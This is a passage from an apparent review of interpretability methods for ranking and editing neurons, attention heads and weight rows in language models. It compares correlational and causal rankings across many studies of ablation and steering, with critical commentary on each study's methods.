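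In the other combinations, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. The Gaussian probe was sometimes more accurate with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the linear probe was with its own top neurons. In other cases, the Gaussian probe failed, and the linear probe was more accurate even with bottom-ranked neurons. The Gaussian probe was also better at learning arbitrary labels attached to words, which suggests it was partly memorising vocabulary. With the same probe throughout, the Gaussian ranking did best for small sets of neurons and the linear ranking for large ones. The difference-of-means ranking usually did worse than both.

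Antverg and Belinkov then altered the top neurons and checked which word the model produced. Zeroing them revealed little. In most cases, they could zero 200 to 400 of the 768 neurons without changing the output, and zeroing more mainly produced common words or stray punctuation. They had more success by shifting each selected neuron towards its average for the other label:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha_i\,\big(q_i(z') - q_i(z)\big)$$

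The multiplier $\alpha_i$ falls from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron towards 0 for the lowest. An edit counts as a success if it changes the attribute but keeps the same base word. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" is a success, but changing it to "prepared" is not. Shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender succeeded on 37% of words, while zeroing the same 50 never succeeded.

The success rate rose as more neurons were altered, then levelled off. The table averages the results at that plateau for English tense, Spanish number and Spanish gender, each at three layers.

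| Ranking | Success rate | Neurons altered |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 36% | 44 |
| Linear probe | 32% | 79 |
| Gaussian probe | 25% | 96 |

The ranking that was usually worst for reading the attributes was the best for changing them. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it tends to select neurons the model uses. But the edit shifts each neuron in proportion to its difference of means, and this ranking puts the neurons with the largest differences first and gives them the largest multipliers. The total change is therefore largest under this ranking for any given number of neurons, which could explain much of its advantage. A fairer test would have matched the size of the edits. The larger change also had more side effects. In the Spanish gender example, 49% of words changed, including 12% that changed in some unintended way.

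### Finding the neurons that retrieve an IP address

Kadir and colleagues studied how models retrieve IP addresses and domain names from a record in the prompt. They used ablation, patching and control questions to narrow the search to between one and nine heads per model, then scored each neuron (one dimension of a head's output) in those heads causally, by ablation, and correlationally, by information gain. The ablation score is the fall in the log-probability of the right answer's first token when they zero the neuron at every token. Information gain measures how much the neuron's activity at the last token reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt asks for part of a record or asks an ordinary question.

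They also trained classifiers to detect retrieval from either the neuron with the largest ablation effect or the full output of the selected heads. The table gives the AUROC of the single-neuron classifier on held-out prompts and of both classifiers on an independent set of internet records mixed with trivia questions.

| Model | Heads selected | Top neuron in the two rankings | One neuron, original data | One neuron, new data | Selected heads, new data |
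|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Same head, different neuron | 0.665 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5 | Same head, different neuron | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2 | Same head, different neuron | 0.969 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

The two rankings agreed on the top neuron in only one of the five models. In Qwen3-8B, the rankings could not have differed on the top head, because only one head was left. Kadir and colleagues compare only the first neuron on each list, so the overlap further down the lists is unknown.

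Part of the disagreement may come from how easy the labels were to separate. The ordinary prompts contained no record and asked for sums such as "What is 67 + 14?" Many neurons could distinguish those prompts from questions about a website's record, and if several did so perfectly, the choice of which to rank first would be arbitrary. The causal ranking may also be unreliable in some models. When Kadir and colleagues replaced the last-token output of the one head selected in Qwen3-8B with its output from a different question, the log-probability of the right answer fell by 0.000 to three decimal places. The model already gave the right answer a probability close to 1, so the head's 128 neurons may have differed very little in their effects.

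The classifiers allow only a limited comparison of the two rankings, because Kadir and colleagues report no result for the one they trained on the top information-gain neuron. The results for the causal neurons show that a neuron's effect on retrieval poorly predicts how well it detects retrieval on other data. On the new data, three of the five single-neuron classifiers did worse than guessing, while the classifiers that used whole heads remained accurate.

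Even the whole-head classifiers could miss a retrieval that the heads took part in. The classifier for Gemma 4 E4B flagged none of 200 prompts in which the model had to retrieve a different field, the number of seconds a computer may store the record. But patching the selected heads' outputs into a prompt that asked something else raised the log-probability of the right number by 2.54, compared with 0.09 for random heads.

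### Removing "literary" neurons

*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports that removing neurons associated with good writing often improved a model's writing. Enkhbayar ran Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and a GPT-4 imitation of about the same length through GPT-2 Medium. He then ranked 32,768 neurons in the model's last eight layers by the standardised difference in their average activity between the two texts.

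Of these neurons, 27,122 differed significantly between the texts at the 5% level, which is a sign of how weak the test is. It treats passages from one story as independent samples of literary prose, but the comparison is between one text by Melville and one by GPT-4, so any consistent difference in subject or vocabulary would count as a difference in literary quality. The passages also overlapped, probably by much more than stated. A 14,000-word text should yield about 50 passages of the stated length and overlap, but Enkhbayar lists 156 from Melville and 153 from GPT-4.

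Zeroing the top ten neurons one at a time raised the style score by 8.8% on average, although four of the ten removals lowered it. Enkhbayar then zeroed increasing numbers of neurons in layer 21:

| Neurons removed | Change in style score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −13.4% |
| 2 | No change |
| 5 | −8.0% |
| 10 | +10.8% |
| 20 | +14.0% |
| 50 | +25.7% |

Amplifying the neurons that were more active on Melville also increased the share of short words, the length of sentences and the number of commas, which are the three things the style score measures. Both removing and amplifying "literary" neurons therefore apparently improved the style. This counts against one possible explanation of the removal result, that these neurons oppose literary style much as a head in GPT-2 small suppresses copying. In a separate test, removing neurons from one to four layers lowered the score every time, by 1.8% to 20.7%.

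The score is a poor measure of literary quality, since a rambling sentence full of short words and commas would score well. One of the unaltered model's continuations is almost word for word what Melville wrote, so an edit that raised its score would move the text away from Melville. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the score may explain some of the paradox. Luck could explain it too, since the experiment used only three prompts and no random neurons for comparison. The experiment shows that the neurons' activity did not reliably predict the effect of removing them, but it is very weak evidence that removing them improves writing.

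### Neurons with several jobs

Both kinds of ranking become harder to interpret if a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it does several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and argues that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

A neuron's correlation with a behaviour is lower if the neuron also carries unrelated signals. Suppose a neuron's activity is the sum of two independent signals of equal variance, and one of them matches the behaviour exactly. The neuron's correlation with the behaviour is then $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. With four such signals it would be 0.5, so the neuron could rank below a unit that copies only the relevant signal and has no effect on the behaviour. If the researcher's prompts involve none of the other signals, the correlation is 1, and the ranking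 doesn't show that editing the neuron will affect other behaviours.

Ablation has a similar limitation, because it measures a neuron's effect only on the prompts the researcher chose. If a neuron helps with both medical questions and French grammar, it will score well in a test on English medical questions, but the test won't reveal that zeroing it may damage the model's French. Averaging can also hide an effect. If removing a neuron raises the target behaviour by 0.6 in one context and lowers it by 0.6 in another, its average score over equal numbers of prompts from each context is zero.

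Several studies in 2026 suggest that these problems are less common than researchers had thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse-autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function when positive and negative activity are counted separately, and about another 7% have two related functions. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

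A neuron in a current language model adds its activity times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so negative activity adds the opposite of what positive activity does. If a neuron serves one function when its activity is positive and another when it is negative, a single correlation combines the two, which can affect the neuron's rank. A researcher could avoid this by scoring each sign separately.

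Cammarata describes the 90% figure as preliminary, and it depends on how one defines a single job and how much weak activity one counts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in more detail in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that most neurons have either one role or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect, though some are genuinely polysemantic. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activity, roughly the top and bottom 3%. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. A correlational score that averages over every token may therefore mostly reflect activity with little causal effect.

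Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron therefore has the same effect on the output in both cases, even though the prompts are about unrelated subjects. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, but the result suggests that many neurons seem to represent a more confusing mix of concepts when judged by their inputs than by their outputs.

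Even if each neuron had a single purpose, researchers could still need to edit many of them to change a behaviour. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts are for predicting text in general, and a single behaviour may need far fewer neurons. The study did not test whether each neuron has one job, so it is not evidence against Cammarata's 90% estimate.

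### A clear meaning without an effect

Editing a neuron may not change the target behaviour, even if the neuron has one obvious function that makes it look like a good choice. Similarly, an attention head can respond to pressure from a user without causing sycophancy.

A neuron can also take part in a behaviour but have little effect when altered alone. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to that fact.

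The gradient estimate, the product of a neuron's change in activity and its gradient, helps separate activity from influence. A forum post, *do we need sparsity afterall*, reports many neurons with a large change in activity but a tiny gradient, and many with a large gradient but little change in activity. Neither group transferred the behaviour from one prompt to the other. The neurons with the largest products had unusually sharp peaks of activity, about twice as high as average, so the more influential neurons also tended to be easier to interpret.

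Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the model's output, without training on labelled examples. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, but the neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. For steering, a neuron's effect on the model's output seems worth checking even when its activity has an obvious interpretation.

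## What happens to the intervention as more units are selected?

Whichever ranking researchers use, they have to decide how many units to alter. A short list may miss most of the units that drive the behaviour. A longer list includes more of them, but also units that have no effect and units that the model uses for other things.

A unit with no effect on the target behaviour may still matter elsewhere, so altering it can damage another ability. Ablating wholly inert units does no direct harm, however many are ablated. But if the edit can cover only a fixed number of units, such as 50, each inert unit takes the place of a causal one.

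Steering adds a risk because it can push a unit far outside its normal range. Suppose a unit's activity stays between 0 and 3, and later layers respond to it only above 10. Ablating the unit does nothing, but steering it to 30 may disrupt the output.

### An illustrative curve

The earlier example of chance correlations, with 50 causal neurons in a pool of 458,752, shows how gains and damage combine. Suppose that altering a causal neuron improves the target behaviour by 1 point. Altering any neuron also does an average of 0.02 points of damage elsewhere, as it would if one neuron in fifty did 1 point of damage. The researcher again has 100 prompts and alters every neuron whose correlation exceeds a cut-off.

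| Cut-off | Neurons altered | Causal neurons among them | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2 | about 2 | 0.04 | about 2 |
| 0.4 | about 31 | about 14 | 0.6 | about 13 |
| 0.34 | about 275 | about 28 | 5.5 | about 22 |
| 0.3 | about 1,150 | about 36 | 23 | about 13 |
| 0.25 | about 5,600 | about 43 | 112 | about −69 |

The values for gain and harm are invented, so only the shape of the curve matters. The net benefit peaks at about 275 neurons, even though nine in ten of them are irrelevant. The best available list can therefore consist mostly of irrelevant neurons, provided that altering them does little damage. If the harm per alteration were 0.5 instead, the list of 31 would already do slightly more harm than good. If alterations did no harm, the net benefit would never fall.

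A perfect causal ranking would put the 50 causal neurons first. The net benefit would rise to 49 at 50 neurons and fall by 0.02 with each further neuron, to 27 at 1,150. A real causal ranking would do worse because its scores contain errors. The effects would also differ in size, so the net benefit would rise more slowly before it began to fall. The researcher should then stop when adding another unit would lower the net benefit.

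Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found a similar rise and fall as they steered more attention heads. However, the example leaves out interactions, so each causal neuron in it contributes the same amount regardless of which others the researcher alters.

### Lists ordered by activity

A small network trained on a navigation task allows a fairly clean comparison of list lengths. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained an agent with 512 recurrent neurons to move along a simulated track and stop in a reward zone. The zone was unmarked on half the trials, so the agent had to use its own speed to work out where to stop.

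Hawes and Nolan ranked neurons causally by silencing each one's output to the other recurrent neurons and measuring how far the most likely stopping place moved. Altering fewer than 2% of the neurons, chosen by this score, shifted the stopping place predictably. They had to alter more neurons when they ranked them by how much each contributed to the network's main patterns of activity, which closely track location.

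Neurons with similar activity could have very different effects on behaviour. To test this, Hawes and Nolan took the 16 neurons whose activity correlated best with location and silenced either the eight with the larger causal scores or the eight with the smaller ones.

Researchers usually alter the top 8 units, then the top 16, then the top 24. If the behaviour has already failed at 16, the result at 24 can't show whether the additional eight units matter. Hawes and Nolan also silenced separate blocks of eight neurons, working down from the most to the least correlated with location, and compared them with random blocks. This design tests each part of the ranking without first silencing everything above it, but it can miss neurons in different blocks that compensate for each other.

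Altering more units will not help if the edit itself does not work. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on a puzzle that involves combining six numbers to reach a target. The model can abandon a line of calculation and go back. By the end of its working, probes could predict with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be right.

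Nwadike and colleagues then varied how many attention heads they steered, choosing the heads either at random or by how far apart the average activations were for right and wrong answers. Neither method consistently improved the answers at any number of heads. In one of the best cases, steering along the difference of class means corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 4 right answers wrong. Steering all 22 heads along the probe directions corrected 3 and made 7 wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

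The choice of heads was probably not the main obstacle. Nwadike and colleagues also optimised steering vectors directly to make correct answers more likely, and the best of these corrected 5 wrong answers but made 3 correct ones wrong. If no direction helps at any head, a better ranking of heads can't make the edit work. Steering at more points in the working changed more answers, but mainly for the worse.

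### Seven ways to rank weight rows

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth et al., 2026) gives the most thorough comparison of rankings across list lengths. It ranks the rows of the weight matrices in a model's attention and MLP layers. Each row computes one number in a layer's output, so zeroing the row sets that number to zero at every token.

They compared seven rankings:

- **Random** puts the rows in arbitrary order.
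- **Magnitude** uses the average absolute weight in the row.
- **Wanda**, a score from research on shrinking models, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input.
- **Mean activation** uses the average absolute value of the row's output.
- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts from the model's output and works backwards, dividing the output score among the units that contributed to it.
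- **Integrated gradients** uses the averaged gradient described earlier.
- **Consensus** combines the ranks from LRP and integrated gradients.

The last three estimate how a row affects the output, so they are causal rankings in the sense used here. Mean activation comes from recordings alone, but it is not strictly a correlational score because it does not compare activity with any label.

Eswar and colleagues removed between 0% and 90% of the rows in five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, starting from either the bottom or the top of each list. They measured the damage by perplexity on Wikipedia text. A good ranking should make removal from the bottom nearly harmless and removal from the top very harmful. They also checked stability, by comparing scores from 8 text samples with scores from 128. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with 30% of rows removed:

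| Ranking | Rank correlation, 8 against 128 samples | Perplexity, bottom 30% removed | Perplexity, top 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830.4 | 8,320,000 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 |

Mean activation ranked the rows almost identically with 8 samples and with 128, but removing the rows it ranked least important left Llama 3.1 with a higher perplexity than uniform guessing would give. Uniform guessing would give a perplexity of about 128,000, the approximate number of tokens in the model's vocabulary.

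The stability is unsurprising, because a row's average activity depends mostly on its weights and hardly changes from one sample of text to another. Researchers who check only whether a ranking is reproducible could therefore choose a wrong one.

Eswar and colleagues summarise each ranking by subtracting the bottom-first perplexity from the top-first one. This measure understates the differences between rankings because the top-first perplexities are so large. Mean activation gets more than half the score of integrated gradients, although its bottom-first perplexity is 1,400 times as high. Dividing the top-first perplexity by the bottom-first one separates the rankings better, giving about 7 for mean activation and 14,000 for integrated gradients.

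The causal rankings also varied in quality. Removing the rows that integrated gradients rated least important gave a perplexity of 98, compared with 1,301 for random rows from the same layers, so the choice of rows mattered. LRP's lowest-rated rows were more harmful to remove than random rows from the same layers, with perplexities of 830 and 459 respectively.

Removing only the rows that both methods placed in the bottom 30% gave a perplexity of 10.7, the lowest in the audit. That set contains fewer rows, which probably explains part of the improvement.

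Selecting 30% of the units was excessive even with the best of the seven rankings. Llama averaged 39.2% on eight tests of reading and general knowledge with the consensus ranking. With the rankings not based on effects, it averaged near 28%, roughly the level of guessing.

### Removing rows to make a model refuse

Eswar and colleagues next looked for rows whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests. For each row, they estimated how strongly it promotes words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", over words that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately". They compared harmful requests with matched harmless ones and scored each row as

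$$S_i = I_i^{\text{harmful}} - I_i^{\text{harmless}} - \lambda L_i$$

Here each $I_i$ is the row's rank within its layer for promoting compliance, and $L_i$ is its rank for predicting ordinary text. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, protects rows that are important for general language.

Before the edit, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests ranged from 2.4% for legal topics to 48.8% for hate. Zeroing the rows chosen by any of the three causal rankings raised the rate to 82–95% for hate and crime. The model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests, and perplexity rose by only 2 to 4 points. Zeroing random rows gave refusal rates of 5% to 38%, depending on the topic.

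Zeroing the rows with the highest mean activation reduced refusal on every topic, including hate, where it fell from 48.8% to 12.4%. Eswar and colleagues suggest that some of these rows support refusal. But this ranking used no information about which requests were harmful, so the result does not show how ranking rows by a difference of class means would have performed.

Measuring side effects only on the matched harmless requests understates them for the successful edits. On a harder set of harmless requests, written to resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on the GSM8K school maths problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points for the hate and crime edits.

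To test whether the particular rows mattered, the researchers compared LRP's selection with the average of three layer-matched random controls per topic:

| Topic | Share of rows zeroed | Refusal with LRP's rows | Refusal with random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
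| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

Removing the rows LRP selected worked better than the controls on every topic. The comparison slightly favours LRP, because Eswar and colleagues picked the list length and $\lambda$ that worked best for it and ran the controls at the same settings, but the gaps are too large for this to explain them. For hate, however, random removal lowered refusal below its original level, so LRP's gain is about 33 percentage points over the unedited model, compared with 54 over the control.

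The medical and legal edits show most clearly how selecting more rows can damage the model. Few rows responded much more to these harmful requests than to harmless ones, so the edits generally needed at least 5% to 10% of all rows. At about 10%, perplexity reached 40 to 52, GSM8K accuracy fell to zero, and the score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell by about 45 percentage points. Zeroing the same share of random rows caused similar damage, so the number of rows seems to have mattered more than which rows were zeroed.

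The largest advantage over the control was on medical requests, and it therefore came from a model that could no longer do school maths. Integrated gradients avoided the worst damage on these topics because it selected fewer units.

LRP and integrated gradients also chose very different rows. Of the rows in either method's top 1%, only 3% to 6% were in both. Removing either set still made the model refuse, which suggests that many different sets of rows can produce the same change. Integrated gradients did better in 9 of 10 comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, while on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B each method did better on half the topics.

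### Choosing heads one at a time or together

A causal ranking usually scores each unit alone, but the researcher then alters the selected units together. Suppose two heads carry the same signal, and patching either one or both changes the behaviour by 0.5. A third head carries a different signal, and patching it changes the behaviour by 0.3. A researcher who selects the top two heads by individual effect will get the two duplicates, although patching one duplicate and the third head would change the behaviour by 0.8.

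Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for gender bias in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*. They used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as a technician and a customer, and made the contrasting prompt by swapping "she" for "he". They patched sets of heads and measured how much the model's preference shifted from the stereotyped continuation towards the other one.

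Greedy selection adds one head at a time, each time choosing the head that helps most given those already in the set. This accounts for duplicates, but each addition requires testing every remaining head. Yan and colleagues' faster method gives each head a dial $m_i$ between 0 (unaltered) and 1 (fully patched), and adjusts all the dials by gradient descent. A penalty pushes each dial towards one end or the other:

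$$\lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1-m_i)$$

The first term keeps the set small, and the second is largest when a dial is at 0.5. The table shows results on the WinoGender dataset, where a value of 0.2 means the probability ratio between the two continuations changed by 20%.

| Model and selection method | 10% of heads | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, ranked singly | 0.191 | 0.201 | 0.203 | 0.205 |
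| GPT-2 Medium, greedy | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.232 | 0.237 |
| GPT-2 Medium, joint gradient search | 0.203 | 0.218 | 0.227 | 0.233 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ranked singly | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.400 | 0.366 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, joint gradient search | 0.366 | 0.444 | 0.477 | 2.449 |

In GPT-2 Medium, the single ranking achieved most of its effect with the first 10% of heads, and quadrupling the list added only 0.014. In Llama, adding heads made the result steadily worse. At 10%, though, the single ranking beat the joint search, so scoring heads together does not always produce a better short list. On a second dataset, WinoBias, Llama's top 10% of heads did worse than the best of 1,000 random sets.

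The joint search has an advantage because it directly maximises the score in the table. The score is also a poor measure of how good an edit is. A ratio can become very large when one probability is close to zero, which may explain the jump to 2.449. An unbiased model would give the two continuations equal probability, so maximising the ratio can overshoot this target. Yan and colleagues' score also doesn't measure fluency or general ability.

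Joint selection does not always take longer than the single ranking. For GPT-2 Medium, the gradient search took about a minute and a half and the single ranking under three minutes, while the greedy search took about six hours.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) found a smaller advantage for joint selection. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 copies of the letters B and C in varying proportions. Changing the proportions shifted the model's preference between two answer words, neither of which was correct. They looked for up to 12 heads that carried this shift.

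The score has a maximum of 1 and averages two quantities. The first is how much of the shift disappears when the heads are zeroed. The second is how closely patching the heads' average outputs from one proportion to the other reproduces the shift. Greedy selection scored 0.01 to 0.08 higher than a ranking by single-head patching, depending on the order of the letters. The ranking patched in only one direction, so it used less information about the score than greedy selection did.

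In further tests with pools of eight heads, between 17% and 31% of possible additions lowered the joint score, partly because the score penalises sets that change the output too much. In one letter order, a single head accounted for about 91% of the shift, leaving little for the others to add. Random heads from the same layers accounted for only 2% to 7%, so Li and colleagues' short lists contained unusually influential heads.

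### True effects that still give long lists

The problem remains even when researchers know the exact effect of every unit. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, studied a model of fruit fly motion vision whose wiring follows a map of the fly's brain. The model has 604 types of connection between cell types, few enough that Dhawan altered each one separately in ten trained versions of the model.

Dhawan then kept only the $k$ connections with the largest true effects and set the others to zero. The reduced model had to reproduce the full model's response on at least six of eight moving patterns, with roughly the right direction and strength. This took a median of 320 connections. Sets chosen by integrated gradients also needed 320, and sets chosen by a simple gradient estimate needed all 604.

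Many small effects can add up to a large one, which a ranking of single effects doesn't show. If 300 connections each contribute 0.2% of the response, none will rank highly, but removing all of them could eliminate more than half of the response. However, Dhawan's test is stricter than most edits because it removes everything outside the list. Changing a behaviour may take far fewer connections than reproducing it.

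In a variant of the test, Dhawan replaced the excluded connections' signals with their averages on the same moving pattern. A greedy search then found sets in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of only 4.5 connections. But only 3 of those 16 sets contained any route from the model's light receptors to its output. The averages still carried information about the pattern, so the excluded connections accounted for most of the model's behavior.

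Adding connections one at a time may also miss shorter sets. Under a different criterion, whether the model's motion-sensitive cells kept their preferred directions, such a search found no sufficient set within 60 additions in any of the ten models. Dhawan also added whole cell types, which succeeded in six models and brought in 71 to 164 connections. Removing these connections one at a time left 13 to 31 that still met the criterion. However, four of the six original sets failed a later check on the strength of the cells' responses, which weakens the result.

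### When every candidate has a tiny effect

A causal ranking is also of little use if none of its candidates has much effect. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) aimed to improve a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They selected 300 sparse features based on how often they were active and how well their activity correlated with errors in the model's answer probabilities, then ablated each feature separately.

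On average, ablating one feature changed the calibration error, the typical gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, by 0.0125 percentage points. Miao and colleagues ranked the features by these effects and steered with the top 50 to 300. Steering didn't improve accuracy or calibration, and often made them worse. With the top 128 features, accuracy fell by 0.12 percentage points and the calibration error rose by 0.14.

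With effects this small, the order may have been mostly noise. The longest list contained all 300 features, so at that length the causal ranking had no effect on which features were selected. The test began with a correlational filter, so the causal ranking left out any influential feature that failed it.

Miao and colleagues conclude that information about correctness is spread too widely for sparse features to control. Their own method, CORAL, instead trains a probe on the whole activation vector. CORAL raised DeepSeek 7B's accuracy on MMLU questions from 50.8% to 54.0%, while CorrSteer, which chooses sparse features by correlation, left it at about 51%.

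But CORAL uses the probe's predictions to adjust the probabilities of the answer options after the model has computed them, leaving the model's activations unchanged. Its success shows that the activations contain useful information about the right answer, but not that a wider edit to them would have worked where the sparse features failed.

### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Researchers can test every possible selection from a list of units if the list is short enough. In November 2026, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* did this for groups of 12 neurons, testing all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets of each group. One experiment used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. The model has to get from the tower to France, then from France to Paris.

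For each question, the experiment replaced the activity of 12 neurons with their activity on a prompt for only the first step. In most cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, "France" in this example. Doing the same with 12 random neurons from the same layers never had this effect.

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | Smallest subset that did so, range across questions | Questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each did so |
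|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

On every question where the full list worked, part of it would have been enough. In many cases, two separate parts were each enough. Similarly, LRP and integrated gradients found largely separate sets of rows that produced refusal. So when a top-k set changes a behaviour, other sets may change it too, and any one member of the set may be unnecessary.

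Separate working subsets were more common when the model originally favored the right answer over the intermediate one by a smaller margin. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where the margin was less than 4 logits, and for 4 of 13 where it was larger. The author chose this threshold after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs testing on new questions.

The sum of single-neuron effects predicted the subsets' effects fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.84 and 0.90, but on average a subset's effect was only about 80% of that sum. This loss is modest compared with the plateau that Yan and colleagues found, perhaps because 12 neurons are far fewer than 40% of a model's heads.

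Some of the change comes from disrupting the right answer and doesn't depend on the intermediate answer patched in. Patching the same neurons with activity from an unrelated two-step question removed a median of 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead, depending on the model.

Another experiment in the same study shows that neurons' effects can add up almost perfectly even when the neurons have little to do with the question. In Qwen3-0.6B, zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the right answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. The sum of the neurons' individual effects predicted the effects of zeroing subsets of them with an $R^2$ of 0.99, and zeroing the whole group had a similar effect on new questions.

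Yet replacing the 12 neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activity hardly varied between questions, so they seem to have supplied a constant offset. Zeroing more neurons like these would damage more answers but would not let the researcher control which city the model names.

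## When is a correlational ranking good enough, and how can the two be combined?

A large causal score does not guarantee a useful edit, as the neurons that supplied a constant offset illustrate. Correlational rankings take less compute to produce, and they sometimes identify units that work well for steering. CorrSteer is the most developed attempt to use them to choose such units.

### CorrSteer

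Cho and colleagues record each sparse feature's activity while the model writes its answer and correlate it with whether the answer was right. They then add the chosen features' decoder directions to the residual stream from the last prompt token onwards. They scale each direction by the feature's average activity on correct answers, which keeps the edit near the feature's natural range.

One version steers with the single most correlated feature in the model. Another takes the top feature from each layer except the first. A third, the pruned version, starts from that list, tests each feature by steering with it alone on validation prompts, and keeps only those that raise accuracy. The table gives percentages for Gemma 2 2B from the 2026 version of the paper, averaged over five random seeds (three for GSM8K).

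| Benchmark | Unsteered | One feature | One per layer | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 52.2 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 30.4 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.6 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | 59.5 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6 | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 |
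| GSM8K (school maths) | 54.4 | 53.6 | 40.3 | 53.1 |

The selection of features clearly matters, because when Cho and colleagues steered with random features, MMLU accuracy fell to 6.3%, mostly because the model stopped answering with a valid letter. But much of the MMLU gain from steering with selected features may also come from the model giving a valid letter more often. In one run, steering raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.3%, while forcing the unsteered model to choose A, B, C or D gave 55.4%. Cho and colleagues reply that features labelled as medical, mathematical and so on kept 89% of the gain after they removed the formatting features. But those labels mostly describe what activates a feature, and such a feature could still make a valid letter more likely.

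The HarmBench gain is much larger, but steering also made the model refuse more safe requests, which Cho and colleagues play down. They write that the model still rarely refuses safe requests, but in their own test of different strengths, these refusals rose from 2.4% without steering to 21.9% at the standard strength. Doubling the strength broke the model, and refusals of harmful requests fell to 7.5%.

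Only the pruned version tests features individually. The other two test the selected set as a whole, which is evidence that the set works but not that each feature does. The pruned version's test is causal, and a feature with no effect cannot pass it because accuracy has to rise. But a feature that changes answers at random can pass, since a change to one validation answer is as likely to help as to hurt. For HarmBench, the validation set was 3% of the data, or about 12 prompts, so one answer changes accuracy by about eight percentage points. This may be why the pruned version's HarmBench score varied so much between seeds, with a standard deviation of 20 points. On GSM8K, features that had each raised accuracy on 50 validation problems slightly lowered it on the test set.

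The share of features that survive pruning roughly measures how well correlation works as a shortlist. In Llama 3.1 8B, 27 of 31 features survived for HarmBench, 24 for MMLU and 5 for MMLU-Pro. Negative correlations were a much worse guide. Subtracting the most negatively correlated feature in each layer cut accuracy on BBQ's unambiguous questions from 75.4% to 12.2%.

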